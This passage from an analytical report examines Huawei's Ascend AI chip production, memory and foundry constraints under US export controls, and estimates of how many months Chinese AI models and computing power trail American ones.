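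In the meantime Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first stacked chip, a phone processor, was in mass production by October 2026 and has 53.5 per cent more transistors for its area, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American rules do not control most of the tools for bonding the layers. But a stack works only if both layers do. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of the stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

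### From the Ascend 910A to the 960

The table compares Huawei's chips with two of Nvidia's. Figures up to 2025 come from Blablová and Rahman, and later ones from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic up to 2025 and 8-bit after that.

| Chip | Available | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
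|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | 2019 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

If Huawei keeps to its plan, it will match the H100's arithmetic speed about five years after Nvidia released that chip. The gap may be wider in practice, since the 910C reached only about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 76 per cent in the table.

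The 950 is slower at this arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. In December 2025, McGuire suggested in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC might have made most or all of the processors in the earlier chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve SMIC's yield. Both explanations imply that Huawei could not get enough chips like the 910C from a Chinese factory.

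The two versions of the 950 have the same processor but different memory. A model first processes a user's whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip needs fast memory because it must fetch the model's parameters for each token. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing questions and the 950DT for generating answers and training, so it can save its scarce fast memory for the work that needs it most.

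The gap is larger for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to run models. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950, and both Epoch AI and McGuire expected Nvidia's chips to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by nine months. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's next chip will be about 9 times as fast in training and 12 or 13 times as fast in inference.

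### More chips and more electricity

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. At the speeds Blablová and Rahman list, the Huawei system performs about 289,000 trillion operations a second, and a rack of Nvidia's B200s performs about 162,000 trillion. A 910C draws 700 watts and a B200 draws 1,000, so the chips in the Huawei system draw about 269 kilowatts and those in the Nvidia rack draw 72 kilowatts. The Huawei system therefore does about 1.8 times as much computing as the Nvidia rack, but its chips use about 3.7 times as much power.

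China can probably supply the electricity, since even McGuire, who supports the controls, thinks it generates at least as much power as the United States. But Huawei also uses more than five times as many chips, and chips are what it lacks. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed over 1,000 such systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them were full size, they held at least 384,000 chips.

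Huawei says its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can join 8,192 chips, though the one it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In a full SuperPoD, data for a distant chip must cross several shared links, which can become congested, so programmers need to keep the busiest exchanges between neighbouring chips. The design may suit mixture-of-experts models, whose experts exchange many very small messages. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well it works.

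Programmers also have to use Huawei's software, CANN, instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind and cites DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026) disagree in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, calling Huawei's software "already mature". They wrote three weeks after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its own programming tools.

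Both views may be right for different users. DeepSeek's engineers can write their own low-level code, while smaller companies rely on ready-made software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Developers had to rewrite large parts of vLLM to make the Ascend version, which still has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

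### Processors and memory from abroad

Huawei's recent output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make, because Huawei built much of it from stockpiled foreign parts. TSMC made many of the processor dies after the United States had forbidden it to supply Huawei. The nominal customer was Sophgo, another Chinese company, but analysts found that the dies matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, and says it has followed all the rules.

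Blablová and Rahman estimate that there were more than two million of these dies, and McGuire estimates nearly three million. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2024 to the end of 2026 Huawei made about 300,000 910B chips, which use one die each, and 1.04 million 910C chips, which use two. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed about three million dies. TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly all of them, though some of its dies must have been faulty and SMIC probably made some of the dies Huawei used.

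The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from South Korea. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the United States restricted sales of HBM to China that December. Each stack held 16 gigabytes, and a 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before any losses. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile and will have used up its share by the end of 2026.

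Chinese chipmakers had also bought DUV machines before the Dutch controls stopped the sales. Unlike dies and memory, these machines can keep printing wafers for years if the factory can get parts and repairs. In the formula for delay, the dies and memory added to Huawei's stock, S, while the machines raised its yearly inflow, F. An analyst who ignores the foreign dies and memory will underestimate Huawei's output in 2025, but projecting that output forward will overestimate what Huawei can make once they run out.

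### Why memory became the tightest limit

One bad layer can spoil a whole stack of HBM. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of being good, 66 per cent of 8-layer stacks and 54 per cent of 12-layer stacks would work. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in large volumes, so it was a natural chokepoint.

The shortage was already visible in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million processor dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked the memory for more. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei got its memory in 2026.

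| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of the chips have Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent chip designers samples of HBM3E, the type that SK Hynix sells for current AI chips, and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's stacks worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. XMC had been building a small production line since early 2024, but nobody had confirmed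 that the line was making anything.

High prices for ordinary memory also give CXMT less reason to hurry into HBM. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 from ordinary memory, which was scarce worldwide. Each wafer it switches to HBM is one it cannot use for that business, though the Chinese government may well insist that it switch.

Huawei says it designs both kinds of memory for its 950 chips itself and calls both HBM, but it does not say who makes them. Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 950PR is closer to phone memory, because a picture of the chip shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei has also announced a faster design that bonds whole wafers together. The Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) warns that the precise alignment this requires could lower yields and raise costs.

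### How much Huawei can produce

The table lists the main estimates. McGuire based his high case on twice the largest public estimate of Huawei's production in 2025, to show that Huawei would stay far behind even if it made that much.

| Estimate | Year | Ascend chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
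| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | About 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Equal to about 1 million H100s | About 1% |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated Chinese production in 2026 at about 1 to 2 per cent of American production. That is close to what Huawei could make with Chinese memory of any kind. The 950PRs and the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM total 990,000 chips, with about 2 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

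In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, the same number as McGuire's high case. The department may have left out chips with TSMC processors, or American officials may have underestimated a rival's stock again, as the CIA had with Soviet uranium. The underestimate hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia, because even 800,000 chips were only a twentieth of Nvidia's output.

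Epoch AI divides the gap that would remain if Huawei had only Chinese HBM into two parts. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia gets, and the other is how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink quickly as CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, with better yields. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Nvidia's chips improve enough over the same period to cancel most of the gain. More memory will therefore help Huawei less and less unless SMIC can also make it better processors, or a lot more of them.

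These forecasts depend on factories that CXMT has not finished, but Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if they were badly wrong. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, in which China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

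### Did the controls build Huawei's market?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Backfire* (2025) that export controls had helped Huawei and hurt American companies. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By May 2025 it had 50 per cent, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted the controls relaxed. Huawei now estimates that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but the Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has checked this independently.

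The critics' best argument is that forcing Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips will improve CANN, the software for those chips. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults, and Chinese developers will do the same for CANN. Some may then stay with Huawei even if Nvidia can sell freely again. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

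The rules on Nvidia's chips left Huawei with little competition in China, but the rules on TSMC, lithography and HBM kept it from making enough chips to supply that market. Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet Chinese demand. It also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei's market share can therefore rise even while China has much less computing power than it wants.

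The Chinese government also created part of Huawei's market by restricting imports of the H20 in 2025. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, before it lost access to TSMC. Without the controls, Huawei would have faced more competition from Nvidia, but TSMC could have made its chips with better equipment and it could have bought Korean memory. The controls have probably helped Huawei win customers and hurt its ability to make chips, and so far the harm looks larger. That could change if CXMT and SMIC expand as planned.

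### DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's chips

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei's chips but weak evidence that it was trained on them, although news reports sometimes treat it as proof that China can build a leading model without Nvidia. Chow and Chen reported that within hours of V4's release in April 2026, Huawei said it had adapted its 950PR and 950DT chips to the model. DeepSeek had tested part of V4's design on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, but the speeds in *DeepSeek-V4* are for running the model, and the code DeepSeek published for that part of the design was for Nvidia's chips.

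DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and together they would match the arithmetic speed of about 81,000 H100s. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training.

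In June a team led by Huawei claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's larger V4 model on 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. The Shenzhen government said the team had adjusted all the model's parameters, which is harder than training a small addition to it (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also describes similar work on Huawei hardware.

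This was an advance because Chinese chips had done well at inference but struggled with training, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. But the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Training V4-Pro from scratch took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 14 months on 1,000 910C chips running at 35 per cent of their top speed, as DeepSeek's Nvidia chips had for V3.

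Other companies have trained models entirely on Chinese chips. The first such model was reportedly Spark 3.5, which the Chinese company iFLYTEK released in January 2024, but it was not among the world's leading models. Huawei says its tests of training on the 950DT have gone well, and it expects many Chinese developers to start training on the chip in 2027. DeepSeek may be one of them, since a Chinese financial newspaper reported in November 2026 that the company would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training V5 on them would be much harder than running V4, and DeepSeek has already failed at a similar attempt with R2.

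## 2025 to 2026: how far behind Chinese models and Chinese computing power are

Chinese developers have yet to train a leading model on Chinese chips, but with Nvidia's chips they stayed roughly half a year behind the best American models through most of 2025 and 2026. The main American cloud companies had about six times as much AI computing power as China could use at home or rent abroad. The capability lag is the time between a result by the leading American model and the same result by a Chinese one. The compute-volume gap is the ratio between the two countries' total AI computing power. A large compute-volume gap can exist alongside a short capability lag, though people often quote one as if it disproved the other.

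### How Epoch AI gets seven months

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Converting scores into months is difficult because companies release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three methods: counting from the American model with the next-higher score, counting from the one with the next-lower score, or fitting a smooth line. The choice makes a big difference for DeepSeek's R1, which scored about 139 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 the previous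 September, and o1 had scored 143 in December. Counting from o1 puts R1 one month behind, counting from o1-mini puts it four months behind, and a straight line between the two puts it about three months behind.

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a gap of seven or eight months at that rate. But the error range for Qwen3-Max alone runs from 140 to 153, almost a year of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

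Epoch AI (2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. The four-month and 8-point figures could both be right if the newest American models improved faster than the trend, because each month of lag would then equal more points.

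### Five answers for one model

There are at least five published estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, lags behind the frontier. Four come from two government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

| Basis of the comparison | Lag of V4-Pro |
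|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose and reported, as read by CAISI | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement in its technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, a long attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and each problem as an exam question, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results:

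chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem. V4-Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90% of the problems that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. V4-Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

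Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test problems. V4-Pro scored within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics. It scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, and 46 to 79 on a set of abstract puzzles that the organisers mostly keep private.

One explanation is that V4-Pro's scores on public tests overstate its general ability, because its developer trained on similar problems or the problems themselves got into the training text. But V4-Pro also did badly on hacking challenges from a public platform, scoring 32 per cent against 71, so exposure to test problems can't explain everything. It may be weaker at long tasks that need many steps.

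Easy benchmarks also make gaps look small. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages do not convert into months, and a few points near the top of a test can hide a large difference. A model that gets 96 per cent right makes four times as many mistakes as one that gets 99 per cent right.

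AISI's results suggest that the lag in hacking ability has narrowed. AISI tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It warns that the narrower gap may not last, because two American models had just made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adjust its setup to get their best performance.

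All these lags are measured from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is a personal estimate that outsiders have little way to check. The delay before release matters if a company uses an unreleased model in its own research, but it matters less for comparing what customers can buy.

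### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the claim that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading American models at designing web pages in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead of it in the overall ranking by another evaluator, Artificial Analysis. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

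A week after K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models had to produce working attacks on 41 flaws in browser software. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public could use them for.

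The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six. He thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice. K3 was clearly the strongest Chinese model so far, but its Arena result for web pages was a poor guide to its other abilities.

By late November the gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from recent changes to the index's tests that hurt Chinese models. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the lag could grow to nine. Most careful estimates for 2026 lie between four and nine months, and the 2023 to 2025 average of seven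 is still a reasonable summary.

### Counting the computing power

Estimates of the gap in total computing power vary more than estimates of the lag, partly because people count different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million American and 4.6 million Chinese chips for the end of 2025, not counting any that Chinese companies had smuggled or rented.

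CSIS's ratio of three to one is almost certainly too low, because it counts weak and strong chips equally. China's 4.6 million chips include 1.9 million slowed-down Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, which CSIS expected to be delivered in 2024 and 2025. But sales of one such model, the H20, stopped in April 2025, after Nvidia had delivered chips with the combined computing power of only about 220,000 H100s.

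Counts in H100-equivalents are a better measure of computing power. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.9 million, including smuggled Nvidia chips, or about 2.7 million counting rented chips. These totals are roughly 10 and 14 per cent of the 20 million or so sold worldwide since 2022. The main American cloud companies own about 16 million.

| What the comparison covers | American lead |
|---|---|
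| Number of chips, end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones (CSIS) | 3 to 1 |
| Share of the world's AI chips in 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5 to 1 |
| American cloud companies against China, with rented chips on the Chinese side | About 6 to 1 |
| American cloud companies against chips inside China | About 8 to 1 |
| Leading developers in each country, including rented chips (IFP, cited by ChinaTalk) | About 16 to 1 |

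The ratio of 16 to 1 covers only the leading developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the chip counts. The ratio for developers could well be larger than the national one, because many of China's chips belong to companies like Tencent that also use them for advertising, video and cloud customers.

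Chinese companies say they are short of chips. DeepSeek said so when it released V4, and Huawei has said so about its Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu delayed its next models in November because it could get fewer advanced chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, reports that Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, had already said the gap with the United States might be widening.

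### Converting a ratio into months

A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still be less than a year behind, because the leader's own computing power was also ten times smaller not long ago. If the leader's resources grow by a factor g each year, and the follower has 1/r as much, the follower is behind by

lag in months = 12 × ln r ÷ ln g

Suppose the computing power behind leading training runs grows fivefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is then about 17 months behind (12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 5). If better training methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, and both sides learn them at the same time, the leader's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. The follower would then reach the leader's present position in only about 10 months.

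| Deficit | Where it might apply | Compute growth alone | With shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One concentrated Chinese project against the leading American company | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | The two countries, with rented chips | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 | Ho's rough figure for a Chinese developer | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 | Leading developers in each country | 21 months | 12 months |
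| 100 | Huawei with only Chinese memory against Nvidia, 2028 | 34 months | 20 months |

If the follower learns each new method six months late, a tenfold compute deficit puts it about 13 months behind instead of 10. Slower progress would also lengthen the lag. If training compute only doubled each year, the same deficit would put the follower 15 months behind even if both sides had the same methods.

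IFP estimates that a 16-fold deficit in computing power causes a 13-month lag, close to the 12 months in the table. The measured lag is only about half as long. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months. In the formula, that equals having about four times as much computing power. Ho separately guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs "several-fold" but less than tenfold. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1.

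ChinaTalk suggests the word "drafting" for how Chinese developers benefit from following others, as cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. Besides distilling American models, these developers can copy methods that others have already proved and buy last year's training data at a fraction of its original price. In an example Ho gives from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

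Chinese developers can also do better than the national ratio by concentrating their chips. The AI Futures Project imagined China putting two thirds of its computing power into a single project, which would then have a tenth of the world's total. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 per cent, at most twice as much, and the forecast put China three to six months behind. At the time of the forecast, DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's computing power. There is little sign of such a project yet. In April 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu both had models about as good as DeepSeek's V4, which suggests that China's chips were still spread over several companies.

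A single training run needs only a small part of the computing power available to China. A tenth of that power is about 270,000 H100-equivalents, which could train Kimi K3 in three days at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached with V3. Even a run the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI tentatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about two months, assuming the chips could work together efficiently.

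Grok 4 also shows why the formula shouldn't be trusted too far. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, used less than a hundredth of the training compute, and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index. The formula would have put it well over a year behind. Ho thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, and K2 Thinking also had good American models to learn from.

### What more computing power buys

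AI companies use only a small part of their computing power to train final models. According to Ho, most of it goes to experiments, such as checking whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can copy some American results. A company with ten times the chips can test more ideas at once and tolerate more failures.

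Chips also limit how many people can use a model. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. Chips explain only part of this gap, since the two products serve different markets. A chip shortage can also delay income. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less money to spend on computing power.

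AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more computing than chatbots. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations to generate each token. If a million agents each generated 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would use as much computing in 23 days as it took to train the model. A country could therefore have a model as good as its rival's but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

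This could become more important if agents do AI research. Ho thinks they already help noticeably but haven't yet changed the competition, and that companies with more chips will gain more as the agents improve. The AI Futures Project modelled a research staff a thousand times larger, made up of AIs as good as the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. On that model, a country short of chips can't make up for the shortage with talented researchers, whether human or AI.

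### Whether the lag will grow

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that fully closing the gaps in the controls would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months". Anthropic also argues that tighter controls and less distillation could produce a commanding lead by 2028, but as a competitor, it would benefit from both.

By the conversion formula, a two-year lead requires 225 times (15²) as much computing power when both sides share methods, and doubling any existing compute gap adds only about three months. If methods stop improving, 25 times as much is enough. The formula no longer applies if methods do not spread at all and both sides improve theirs at the same rate from different starting points. The lead then depends on how far apart they began. For the lag to reach two years soon, Chinese developers would have to lose nearly all their foreign chips,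 or lose access to American methods and models. However, they would keep the Nvidia chips they already have, which would take years to become obsolete.

In the second half of 2026, Chinese developers became more likely to lose both rented chips and the data they distil from American models. The November rule on remote access restricts chip rental, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have unused capacity. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Both companies are judging their own work, and Chinese developers can still learn from a programming agent's actions, which, ChinaTalk points out, remain visible to the customer even when its reasoning is hidden.

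The strongest evidence that followers can stay close is that they have done so since 2023. China's lag has not grown steadily in that time, and it shrank in AISI's hacking tests. But Ho thinks the total compute gap has probably not changed much either, so the lag would be steady even if computing power decides the outcome. American companies are now spending more on building data centres than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did at their peaks, and he doubts the gap will narrow in the next two or three years. CSIS expects China to be able to match the largest American training runs for a while by pooling its chips, but to struggle once a single run needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030.

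The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kimi K3 and AISI's results support the view that followers stay close, while the November scores and Zhipu's delays support McGuire's view. The rule on rented chips came too late in 2026 to show its full effect, so the models that Chinese companies train during 2027 will be a much better test.

A longer lag might also matter less than McGuire implies. Michael Horowitz, his colleague at the Council, argues that cheap models good enough for most work can spread China's influence without leading on benchmarks. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same coffee shop website, and most produced one that worked. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). It cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, so low prices are not unique to Chinese models. Airbnb,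 DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers. Because the models are open-weight, foreign customers can supply their own chips, and China's chip shortage does not limit how widely the models are used. But the Chinese developers may earn little or nothing from this use.

### What the lag would have been without controls

McGuire credits the controls with helping the United States get its seven-month lead. The lead alone can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how long it would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules on AI chips, so it doesn't cover the period before them.

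A shortage of money is another possible cause. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. The AI Futures Project's figures can be used to roughly separate the two. It reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimated that the controls made their computing about 60 per cent more expensive. Chinese companies would then get 6.4 times less computing than American ones (4 × 1.6), compared with 4 times less without the controls. If the two sides share methods, a 6.4-fold deficit equals a lag of about eight months, and a 4-fold deficit a lag of about six.

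On those assumptions, the controls account for only two months of the lag. The true effect could be much larger, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted. It could also be smaller, since with plenty of chips they might have put less effort into efficient methods and distillation, and the Chinese government might have restricted Nvidia's chips anyway to protect Huawei, as it did with the H20. The controls may also have lengthened the lag by speeding up American developers, if the chips that Nvidia could not sell to China went to them instead.
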